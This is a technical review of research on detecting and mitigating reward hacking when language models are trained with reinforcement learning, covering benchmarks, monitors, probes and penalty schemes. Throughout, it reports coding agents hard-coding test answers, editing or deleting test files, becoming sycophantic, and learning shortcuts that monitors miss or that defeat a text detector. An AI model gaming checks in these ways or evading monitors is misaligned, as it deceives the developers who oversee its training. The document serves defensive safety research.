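*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released November 2025) compares several checks for reward hacking on 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A coding agent had ten minutes per problem to work in a folder with four files: the problem, a solution template, the test cases and a script that ran the tests. The agent could read and change any of them, so it could copy the expected outputs into its program or rewrite the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem.

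Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Their tests accepted only one of several valid answers, or contained a case that broke the problem's own rules. The results for three commercial agents were:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *145 unambiguous problems* | | | |
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
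| Hard-coded test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| *9 ambiguous problems* | | | |
| Hard-coded test answers | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

On the unambiguous problems, a rate of 0.7% corresponds to a single run, so small differences between the agents mean little. Hard-coding was much more common on the ambiguous problems, some of which were almost impossible to pass honestly.

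A *heuristic* solution might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as hacking, or 25.3% with heuristics included. In training, a heuristic that passes the tests gets the same reward as a real solution, so a developer should probably flag heuristics as well as reward hacks.

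The researchers also ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a common agent framework. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked unusually often on the unambiguous problems. Hacking showed no significant trend over time across all ten models, but newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less than older ones. The problems stayed the same, so newer models may now hack on harder tasks instead.

The held-out check flags a program that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden test. It flagged 14 runs across the three commercial agents. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test, so requiring two failures would have removed those false alarms, though it might also have missed some hacks.

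The check also missed hacks, flagging only two of the five that human reviewers confirmed on the unambiguous problems. In two of the missed hacks, the program hard-coded only some of the answers and failed even the visible tests. In the third, Gemini modified the test script but submitted a correct program. Three heuristic programs also passed every hidden test because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly.

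Rollouts that fail the visible tests matter less in training if the reward requires passing all of them, but they can be an early sign that the policy has started trying to hack. Held-out tests require only a few more executions of the program, so a developer can run them on every rollout as soon as it finishes. The tests are no longer an independent check if their results are used in the reward.

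A file check takes even less compute. The training program records a fingerprint of each test file before the rollout and checks afterwards whether it has changed. On the unambiguous problems, the check found one modified test script and five deletions, all by Gemini. All six programs were correct, and Gabor and colleagues think the deletions came from training the model to clean up its own test files. File checks therefore reliably detect that a file changed, but they don't show whether the change helped the policy pass.

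A before-and-after comparison also misses a file that the policy changes and then restores. A log of every write would catch this, but neither method would catch a program that reads the expected answers without changing the file, or one that alters the test code in memory while it runs.

### Language-model judges

A judge can look for these cases in the code. In EvilGenie, the judge reads the problem statement and the final program, then classifies the program as a hack, a heuristic or an honest attempt. It doesn't see the test files or the agent's earlier steps, so it can't replace a file check.

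GPT-5 raised three false alarms and missed two hacks in 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code. Gabor and colleagues count 12 hacks in these runs, though their outcome tables add up to 11. Both misses and two of the false alarms were on ambiguous problems, where it was often debatable whether a solution was a hack.

GPT-5 missed no hacks on the unambiguous problems, but the two agents produced only four there. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also made no errors on these problems. People reviewed 27 cases, mostly ones that an automatic method had flagged, and only spot-checked the rest, so the count could omit hacks that every method missed. The results show that judges can recognise obvious exploits in short programs, but not how often judges miss hacks in harder cases.

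Judges raised more false alarms on larger tasks. Gabor and colleagues compare their EvilGenie results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which used longer and more complex software and research tasks. Judges missed 16.7% of hacks in both, but the false alarm rate was 4.6% for METR and 1% in EvilGenie. When hacking is rare, a large share of alarms can be false even at the lower rate.

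In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of six models as monitors, using 5,021 responses from six public datasets. Each monitor read the prompt and the whole response, including any tool calls, and estimated the probability of hacking. They measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen clean response. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

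The best monitor, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 0.962, and the worst, GPT-5 Nano, 0.817. At a threshold of 50%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses, compared with 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. A developer who uses a cheap model therefore needs to choose the threshold using labelled examples rather than default to 50%.

The four strongest monitors that completed the test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-use transcripts than on the other four datasets. The share of hacks they caught was also 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower. The datasets differ in more than length, so this doesn't prove that length was the cause. The test left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which are common in agent training.

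Giving a monitor the policy's reasoning doesn't always help. Removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen monitor from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set. Irrelevant text may distract small monitors more than large ones.

Another way to handle long transcripts is to have a model first quote the suspicious parts, then judge only the quotations. When Qwen Flash did both steps, its AUROC was 0.958, close to its result on the full text. When GPT-5 Nano chose the quotations, the AUROC fell to 0.879, because the judge couldn't use evidence that the weaker model had left out.

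Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen monitor on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its AUROC rose on five of the six held-out datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. A monitor trained on known hacks can therefore get worse at recognising other kinds, which matters when a policy is likely to find new ones.

Judging every rollout takes a lot of compute. A batch of 8,192 rollouts, the size DAPO used, contains about 82 million tokens if each rollout has 10,000. A random sample of 1% would be 82 rollouts. If 2% of all rollouts were hacks, that sample would have an 81% chance of containing at least one. Random samples are useful for finding new hacks, while sampling passing rollouts with large advantages is better for finding the hacks that affect training most.

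### TRACE: how soon the policy could have answered

A monitor that reads text can fail when the text contains no sign of the exploit. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, call such exploits *implicit* reward hacking. In one of their examples, the correct answer appears in the prompt disguised as a problem number. The policy works through the problem, gets a different result, and then "corrects" itself to the leaked answer. A reader would see an ordinary solution with a correction near the end.

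Their method, TRACE, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The name stands for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, and the method assumes that using a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task. It works as follows:

1. Take a finished rollout and cut its reasoning at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the policy has to answer immediately.
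3. Score the answer with the training grader, including any loophole it has. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers and averaged their rewards. In code, they generated one program and usually used the share of tests it passed.
4. Plot the expected reward against the percentage of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
5. Flag the rollout if this area is larger than the average for the policy before training.

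Two invented rollouts show why a shortcut gives a large area. Both receive full reward for the finished answer:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

With cuts 25% apart, the area is 0.25 × (half the first value + the middle three values + half the last value). This gives 0.25 × (0 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.325 for the honest rollout and 0.25 × (0.3 + 2.8 + 0.5) = 0.90 for the rollout that uses the leaked answer. The honest rollout has the smaller area because its policy needs most of its reasoning to find the answer, while the other policy can copy it from the prompt. If the average area before training was 0.45, TRACE would flag only the rollout that uses the leaked answer.

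Making the reasoning longer doesn't hide the shortcut, because TRACE cuts the reasoning at percentages of its length and the policy can answer early at any length. In the experiments, reasoning length changed similarly for hacking and non-hacking policies, but the TRACE score rose only when hacking began.

### Results in mathematics and code

Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained policies on math and code tasks with four planted loopholes. In the math tasks, the prompt leaked the answer as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In the code tasks, the prompt contained a solution that the policy was not supposed to use, or the grader accepted any program containing the word "else".

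To label leaked-answer hacks, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the policy failed. To label hacks that exploited faulty graders, they rescored the same response with the fault removed. These tests give more reliable labels than asking a judge, but they work only when someone knows the loophole.

TRACE improved on the F1 score of the strongest mathematics monitor tested, a model with 72 billion parameters, by more than 65%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. In code, TRACE improved on the score of a monitor with 32 billion parameters by more than 30%.

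In one test of a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE still made many errors, with an F1 of 0.6, but the monitor stayed below 0.1 even though the prompt had told the policy to disclose any use of the supplied solution.

The monitor did better when the loophole took some work to use. When the hint gave 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, the policy had to calculate it, and the calculation often appeared in its reasoning. Monitors and TRACE can therefore complement each other, since the policy can use a loophole early in its reasoning if it is too simple to need written steps.

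The researchers also used TRACE to look for an unknown loophole. They divided rollouts into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the loophole, which was that the problem numbers leaked the answers. But the prompt had told the model that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts", which gave away much of what it was supposed to find. The result supports using TRACE to group rollouts, but it is weak evidence that a model can find a loophole without help.

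### When an honest solution looks like a shortcut

TRACE measures how early the policy can earn the reward, but a policy can earn it early without hacking. If a problem asks for 17 × 3, a capable policy might score 0.8 without any reasoning and 1.0 at every later cut. The area would be 0.98, even larger than for the leaked answer.

Several kinds of honest rollout can produce this result:

- **Single-step problems.** The policy can find the answer without writing anything down.
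- **Problems it has already learned.** The policy may remember the answer from earlier training. This isn't the reasoning the developer wants, but it isn't necessarily an exploit of the grader.
- **Overlong reasoning.** A policy may reach the answer a third of the way through and spend the rest checking it, which raises the area.
- **Few possible answers.** Random guessing on a true/false question earns 0.5 on average at every cut.

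Comparing rollouts with the initial policy handles some of these cases, but the threshold is one average for all tasks, so a rollout on an easy problem can score above it without any hacking. Comparing each rollout with the initial policy's score on the same problem would be safer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest testing both the initial and trained policies on clean problems to measure how much overlong reasoning has raised the scores. The initial policy may also already use an obvious hint, which would make the threshold too high.

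TRACE needs written reasoning that leads to an answer. One small coding policy learned to use the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so neither TRACE nor a reasoning monitor could assess it. TRACE is also hard to apply to an agent that edits files over many steps, because cutting the text short doesn't undo the edits.

The compute TRACE needs depends on the number of cuts and the length of each answer. Ten cuts with five answers each add 50 answers per rollout. Each answer may be only a few tokens in mathematics but a complete program in code. TRACE is therefore better suited to samples from saved checkpoints than to every rollout in a batch.

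*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method that doesn't need a grader. It compares each early answer with the policy's final answer and records when at least four out of five match. In a test on 50 school mathematics problems, the answers reached that level of agreement after a median of 73% of the reasoning in ordinary rollouts, but after only 3% when the prompt gave the answer. The model had 3 billion parameters and hadn't learned to hack through training, so the test shows that the method can detect the use of an obvious hint but doesn't establish that it would detect a learned exploit. On easy problems, the answers matched early whether or not the prompt gave the answer.

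Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested TRACE again and got lower scores. In mathematics, its F1 was at most 0.53 at early checkpoints, before hacking became dominant. The original mathematics test started only once the hacking policy earned more reward than the honest one, which probably made the hacks easier to detect. On multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can guess the right answer, TRACE scored about 0.6.

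Their own method scored about 0.8 on the logic questions and on code. For each rollout, it calculates how training on that rollout would change the model's weights and compresses this gradient into a short list of numbers. It then uses these numbers to sort the rollouts into two groups, and someone inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks. The method needs access to the policy's weights and a gradient calculation for every rollout. It also became less accurate when more than 90% of the rollouts were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

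### Adversarial Reward Auditing

When the grader is a learned reward model, its internal activations can contain information missing from its final score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) trains a detector on those activations before the main run starts.

They keep the reward model fixed and train two other models against each other. The *Hacker* is a language model that searches for answers with high scores. The *Auditor* is a small network that reads the reward model's last internal layer and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is:

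reward-model score + 0.5 × ln(Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)

The Hacker loses only 0.05 if the Auditor gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being genuine, but 1.15 if the probability is 0.1. The Hacker therefore has to find answers that the reward model overrates and the Auditor doesn't recognise as hacks, and the Auditor then trains on them. A further penalty stops the Hacker from producing nonsense.

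Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good, so the researchers filter them before using them as examples of exploitation. For each prompt, they already have one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. They calculate:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the Hacker's score minus the preferred answer's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does, based on the reward model's activations. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, then G is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. With a C of 0.2, the suspicion score is 0.4. With a C of 0.9, it falls to 0.05, because the answer seems to have improved in the way people wanted.

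G does most of the work. Leaving out C lowered the Auditor's average AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.78.

During the main run, the training program multiplies each reward by the Auditor's probability, raised to a power of 2 or 3. At a power of 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with 0.21 keeps about 4%. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Measure | Before RL | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
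|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Success on held-out code tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The sycophancy test checks whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. For the "retrained reward model" column, the researchers used the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model instead of running an Auditor. Retraining helped, but less than the Auditor did. Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed code tests nearly five times as often as before training.

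The detection figures are harder to interpret. Beigi and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, but also false-alarm and miss rates between 4.4% and 8.6%. An Auditor with those error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same data, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests.

One test used 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with high reward scores. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploitative ones 0.21. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. The genuine answers came from the original preference data, so the Auditor may have learned partly to recognise where an answer came from. A fairer test would use genuine and exploitative answers from the same policy.

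### How well the Auditor transfers

An Auditor trained on sycophancy could also detect padded answers, and one trained on padding could detect sycophancy, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An Auditor trained on chat answers may therefore not work on code.

The effect on training followed a similar pattern. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced average length from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. An Auditor trained on all three problems reduced code gaming to 21.4%, close to the 19.6% achieved by an Auditor trained on code alone.

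Hacking also transferred to other types of task. A Hacker trained only to game code tests became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%. A developer who finds an exploit in one type of task should therefore check rollouts from other types too.

Training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. The Auditor can then check every rollout with little extra computation, because it reads activations that the reward model has already calculated. But it works only with a learned reward model that stays fixed during training and whose internals are available. It can't catch mistakes that people made in the preference data. The researchers also freeze the Auditor during the main run, so if the run is long enough, the policy might find exploits that the Hacker didn't.

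A detector can use the policy's activations instead of the reward model's. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that produce a hacking signal at each token. The signal often appeared before any evidence of hacking in the final output, so a program could flag a rollout while the policy was still generating it. The experiments used one benchmark and a few model families.

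### Choosing a method

Wang, Tian and colleagues classify hacks by whether the policy exploits surface features, gaps in its reasoning that the grader ignores, the grader itself, or the environment. Each leaves different evidence, so the best check depends on the task:

| Task | Check every rollout with | Check a sample with | If internals are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs with tests | File checks and held-out tests | A judge that reads the program | Gradient fingerprints |
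| Long tasks with tools | File checks and a log of writes | A strong judge that reads the full transcript | Probes, after testing on similar tasks |
| Mathematics with a known answer | The ordinary grader | TRACE and a judge that reads the reasoning | Gradient fingerprints |
| Multiple-choice questions | The ordinary grader | A judge that reads the reasoning | Gradient fingerprints |
| Open-ended answers with a reward model | The Auditor, if available | A second judge and human review | The Auditor |

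A developer who can see only finished outputs is limited to tests, file checks and judges. TRACE requires making the policy continue from truncated reasoning, which many commercial services don't allow. Developers training their own policy can do this, and can usually read its activations and gradients too.

Once a check has flagged a rollout, the most direct way to confirm the hack is to remove the suspected loophole and let the policy try again. If the policy passes seven of eight attempts when a file contains the expected answers, but only one of eight when the file is missing, the file almost certainly explains most of the passes. If it still passes seven without the file, either it can solve the task or there is another loophole, and someone should read the new attempts.

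## What to change in training once hacking is detected

Once a developer confirms that a policy is hacking, the simplest responses are to penalise the flagged rollouts, leave them out of the update, or repair the grader. The developer can also add penalties as new hacks appear. Two other approaches, both more experimental, are to confine what the policy learns from hacks to parameters that the developer can later delete, and to act on the policy's internal representations.

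### When a penalty stops hacking from paying

Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1. The monitor catches it with probability d, and the program then subtracts a penalty L. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p. On average a hack earns 1 − dL and an honest attempt earns p, so hacking pays as long as:

1 − dL > p

If p is 0.2, the monitor has to catch more than 80% of hacks when L is 1, but only more than 40% when L is 2. When L is 0.5, even a perfect monitor isn't enough, because a caught hack still earns 0.5, which is more than p.

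Setting L to 1 gives a caught hack the same reward as a failure. That penalty is too weak for a task the policy can't solve honestly (p = 0), because hacking then has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at any detection rate below 100%.

False alarms raise the requirement. If the monitor also flags honest attempts with probability f, an honest attempt earns p − fL, and hacking stops paying only when:

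(d − f) × L > 1 − p

With f at 5% and L at 2, the monitor now has to catch 45% of hacks instead of 40%. A larger penalty would lower that figure, but it would also reduce the average reward for honest attempts. When L is 10, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average. An empty answer that the monitor doesn't flag earns 0, so the policy gets more reward by giving up. This happens whenever f is greater than p / L, which is only 2% at this penalty.

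Leaving flagged rollouts out of the update avoids that problem but deters hacking less. A caught hack has no effect on the update, while a missed one still gets a reward of 1. As long as the monitor misses some hacks, the average reward of the remaining rollouts is above p, so hacks have a positive advantage and honest attempts have a negative one on average. A better monitor slows the spread of the hack but can't reverse it unless it catches every instance.

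### Why a hack the monitor can't see gains from the penalty

Most graders have more than one loophole, and a monitor may recognise only some of the hacks. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four hacks that the monitor catches, one that it misses, one honest pass and two honest failures. The advantages are:

| Rollouts | No monitor | Flagged rollouts left out | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
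| Four caught hacks | +0.58 | none | −0.90 |
| One missed hack | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.51 |
| One honest pass | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.51 |
| Two honest failures | −1.73 | −1.00 | +0.30 |

Without a monitor, the hack that the monitor would miss gets no higher advantage than the hacks it would catch. Penalizing the caught hacks lowers the group's average reward, which raises the missed hack's advantage to more than two and a half times its previous value.

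The honest pass gains just as much as the missed hack within this group. But if the hack works on every prompt and honest work succeeds on only one in five, training will reward the hack far more often. Leaving out the flagged rollouts has a weaker version of the same effect.

### Repairing the grader or the task

A developer who can close the loophole doesn't need to rely on a monitor. *From Rebound to Remedy* reports a stress test in which Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained with and without write access to the tests. After training with access, it hacked 99.9% of the time when it could, and solved only 1.2% of test problems when it couldn't. After training without access, it hacked 2.5% of the time and solved 15.2%. None of the paper's mitigations did as well, and the paper notes that restricting permissions is usually simpler than its own method.

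Making the tasks easier also helps, because it raises p. In the same experiments, Phi-4-mini stopped returning to test rewriting when the researchers replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. A Llama model that solved fewer of the easier problems still returned to it. The researchers then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and hacking took over sooner in both models as they lowered the limit from 50 to 10.

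An easy first repair is to remove or correct flawed tasks, the most extreme of which no honest solution can pass. Gabor and colleagues found far more hard-coding on EvilGenie's ambiguous problems than on its clear ones.

A repaired grader stops rewarding the hack, but the policy may continue to hack for a while. A developer can also return to a checkpoint from before the hack spread, as Anthropic has done in production.

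### How HACKTRACE detects shortcuts

Some loopholes are hard to close. For example, a policy that can't edit the visible tests can still hard-code their answers. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well penalties work in this situation.

They first collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, at competition programming problems. The model had up to three turns per problem and saw the results of the visible tests after each one. In one version it could edit the tests, and in the other it could change only its own program. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts, and a fixed rule labelled the rest.

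The labels mark whether the model tried a shortcut, regardless of whether it worked. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, and most ranked attempted shortcuts as less likely to be hacking than honest work. Detectors trained on attempts had AUROCs of at least 0.95. A penalty needs to cover failed attempts too, since a policy that keeps trying may eventually succeed, as Phi-4-mini did.

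HACKTRACE reads activations that the model has already calculated while writing its program. The main version works as follows:

1. It takes the activations at two of the model's 36 layers for each token.
2. A linear formula turns them into a score for that token.
3. The average of the eight highest token scores becomes the score for the whole attempt.

HACKTRACE takes about 3 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a *self-report probe* from earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. That probe shows the model its finished files, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at the end. It needs an extra pass through the model and takes about 31 milliseconds. The two were almost equally accurate on problems not used to train them, with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.993. Adding simple features of the final files raised HACKTRACE's AUROC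 to 0.997, but the penalties used only the activations.

### Cheating at each penalty strength

For the reinforcement learning runs, Jiang and colleagues used the version with read-only tests and this reward:

reward = 1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0, minus λ × monitor score

The monitor score lies between 0 and 1, and λ corresponds to L. Each run lasted 120 steps, and each step used eight rollouts on one problem. Every 20 steps, the policy attempted 60 held-out problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each pass was honest.

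Some runs mixed in problems whose visible tests contained a wrong answer, which no honest program could pass. Without a penalty, between 82% and 91% of passes were cheating, and only 5% to 8% of attempts were honest passes. With penalties, the results were:

| Training problems | λ | Cheating share of passes: HACKTRACE | Cheating share of passes: self-report | Honest passes per attempt: HACKTRACE | Honest passes per attempt: self-report |
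|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 10 | 4.7% | 3.8% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Solvable, newer HACKTRACE | 10 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| Solvable, weaker limit on drift | 10 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 27.3% | 29.3% |
| Mixed | 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| Mixed, newer HACKTRACE | 10 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 29.5% | 28.5% |
| Solvable | 2 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 28.7% | 29.2% |
| Solvable, newer HACKTRACE | 2 | 3.0% | 15.5% | 31.5% | 29.2% |
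| Mixed | 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |

The newer HACKTRACE is the version described above, trained on more complete labels. The other rows use an earlier version that combined the token scores differently.

Both monitors worked well at a weight of 10. The 15.5% figure for the self-report probe at a weight of 2 is less certain. It is an average over eight runs, and an appendix lists 2.8% for four runs, so a few bad runs probably account for most of it.

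Low weights failed because cheating still earned more reward than failing. At a weight of 0.5, HACKTRACE gave cheating passes an average score of 0.88, which left them a reward of 0.56. Failed attempts got about −0.08, so cheating was still the policy's best option on the unsolvable problems. At a weight of 1, cheating was still slightly better, with a reward of about 0.11 for a cheating pass and −0.05 for a failure.

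The calculation doesn't explain why HACKTRACE did worse than the self-report probe at 0.5. HACKTRACE gave cheating passes higher scores than the probe did, so it removed more of their reward, yet the policies trained with it cheated more. With further training, the gap widened to 95% for HACKTRACE against 41% for the probe. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this.

At a weight of 1, HACKTRACE did better than the self-report probe when training ran longer. Between steps 260 and 360, its policies no longer cheated, while half of the passes under the probe still came from cheating. Only four pairs of runs allow a direct comparison, and the uncertainty is large.

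Most of these results come from prompts that invited the model to cheat. The prompt for read-only tests described hard-coding as acceptable, and replacing it with a neutral prompt cut the share of attempts with a shortcut from 22% to 0.9%. When the model could edit the tests, a milder prompt made little difference, with shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts compared with 16.3% with the original prompt. An attempt can also pass the visible tests honestly but fail the hidden ones. With penalty weights of 2 or more, 16% to 18% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

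### When a strong penalty makes the policy give up

At a weight of 10, the self-report probe caused a different failure by penalizing honest passes. Late in the first 120 steps on solvable problems, these passes lost an average of 1.99 to the penalty, about twice the reward for passing, compared with 0.05 under HACKTRACE.

Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of these runs to step 360. Under the self-report probe, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2%, and the share of attempts with an empty program rose from 41% to 90%. Under HACKTRACE, honest passes fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%. The policies trained with the probe had mostly stopped submitting code, as the calculation predicts when false alarms remove more reward than honest work adds.

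A developer watching only the cheating rate would have missed this, because the rate ended at zero under both monitors. The developer also needs to plot the number of honest passes and the share of empty answers separately.

Retraining the self-report probe on the more complete labels fixed most of the problem. Honest passes then averaged 26.2% between steps 260 and 360, compared with 19.9% for the newer HACKTRACE, though this difference is too small to be reliable. Label quality therefore seems to matter more than which activations the monitor reads.

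Penalising only scores above 0.5 protected most honest code and kept honest passes at 17.1% over the same steps, but 5.2% of passes involved cheating.

### A text-based detector that stopped working

Jiang and colleagues also used a detector that scored the words in the final files. At first it separated cheating passes from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.96. By step 240, after the model had trained against the detector at a weight of 10, the AUROC had fallen to 0.14, so the detector usually rated cheating passes as cleaner than honest ones.

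Cheating made up 5.6% of passing training rollouts between steps 21 and 120, and 46% over the next 120 steps. The detector scored 339 of the 344 shortcuts in that later period below 0.5. HACKTRACE, which was not used in those runs, flagged 96% of the same shortcuts.

Most of the later shortcuts came from a few runs, so the exact AUROC is uncertain. Another detector that reads code, based on 22 simple features of the finished files, didn't fail this way. It kept an AUROC of 0.98 when used as a penalty, and only 1.2% of passes on held-out problems were cheating between steps 140 and 240. A 100-step trial would have made the two detectors look much more alike than they were.

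### Adding penalties as new hacks appear

A developer who trains against a learned reward model usually has no list of hacks to give a monitor. MiniMax responded to length bias by recalibrating its grader during the run. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model alone and build up a list of penalties while training continues. Their method, Dynalize, does the following every five steps:

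1. It samples 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, and marks whether each one had a positive or negative advantage.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour.
3. It writes at most one new penalty, which needs evidence from at least two groups and must not duplicate an existing one.
4. It drops any penalty that none of the sampled rollouts triggered.

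A smaller model then checks every new rollout against the list, and the program subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that applies. The search for new penalties runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. They tested it on a separate benchmark for each task:

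| Measure | Reward model only | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The policy trained on the reward model alone earned higher scores from that model on both tasks, but its benchmark results declined. Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but the policy's best checkpoints were still worse than Dynalize's.

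The habits Dynalize found were often harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Under Dynalize, the "Okay" replies spread just as fast until the penalties explicitly included that habit. By the end, the average counselling reply showed more than four of the listed habits without penalties and fewer than two with them. The benchmarks are better evidence, because this comparison favors Dynalize by using the same list the policy trained on.

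Retraining the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found didn't stop hacking. Training with the retrained reward model alone still gave worse results than adding Dynalize.

### Confining hacks to removable parameters

Another response lets the policy hack during training and removes what it learned afterwards. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, call their version GRAFT. It adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Training works as follows:

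1. The policy writes rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the grader scores them as usual.
2. A rollout that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters.
3. A flagged rollout updates only the "forget" adapter, with double weight.
4. The policy also trains with only the "retain" adapter switched on, usually on separate tasks without known loopholes.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

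The monitor determines where the policy learns but never changes the reward. A hack it misses therefore receives no more reward than one it catches, as in the "no monitor" column of the table above.

Ward and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic puzzle in which Qwen3-8B returned both its solution and the code that tested it. There were three main kinds of hack, and the monitor could detect only one. At the start, the policy hacked in 4.7% of rollouts, and more than half of these hacks were of kinds the monitor couldn't detect.

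A reward penalty eliminated the kind of hack the monitor could detect, but a kind it could not detect rose to about 26% of rollouts, so the monitor would have reported no hacking. With GRAFT, up to 38% of rollouts contained hacks during training, but the rate fell almost to zero when the researchers deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the puzzles without loopholes, the final model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When every rollout updated both adapters, about 22% of rollouts still contained hacks after the deletion, so separating the updates was necessary.

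A repeat of the comparison used six toy environments and a 135-million-parameter model. Penalising flagged rollouts produced policies that hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor missed, and so did leaving those rollouts out of training. GRAFT reduced both the hacks the monitor caught and the ones it missed.

An undetected hack updates both adapters, but Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the retain adapter may learn little from it. The policy already gets full reward from the hack it has learned, so it is less likely to explore others. The forget adapter may also make all hacks more likely, which leaves less for an update to change. Or the forget adapter may absorb most of the update because it already contains the relevant features. The researchers have good evidence from the puzzle for the first explanation but only limited evidence for the other two.

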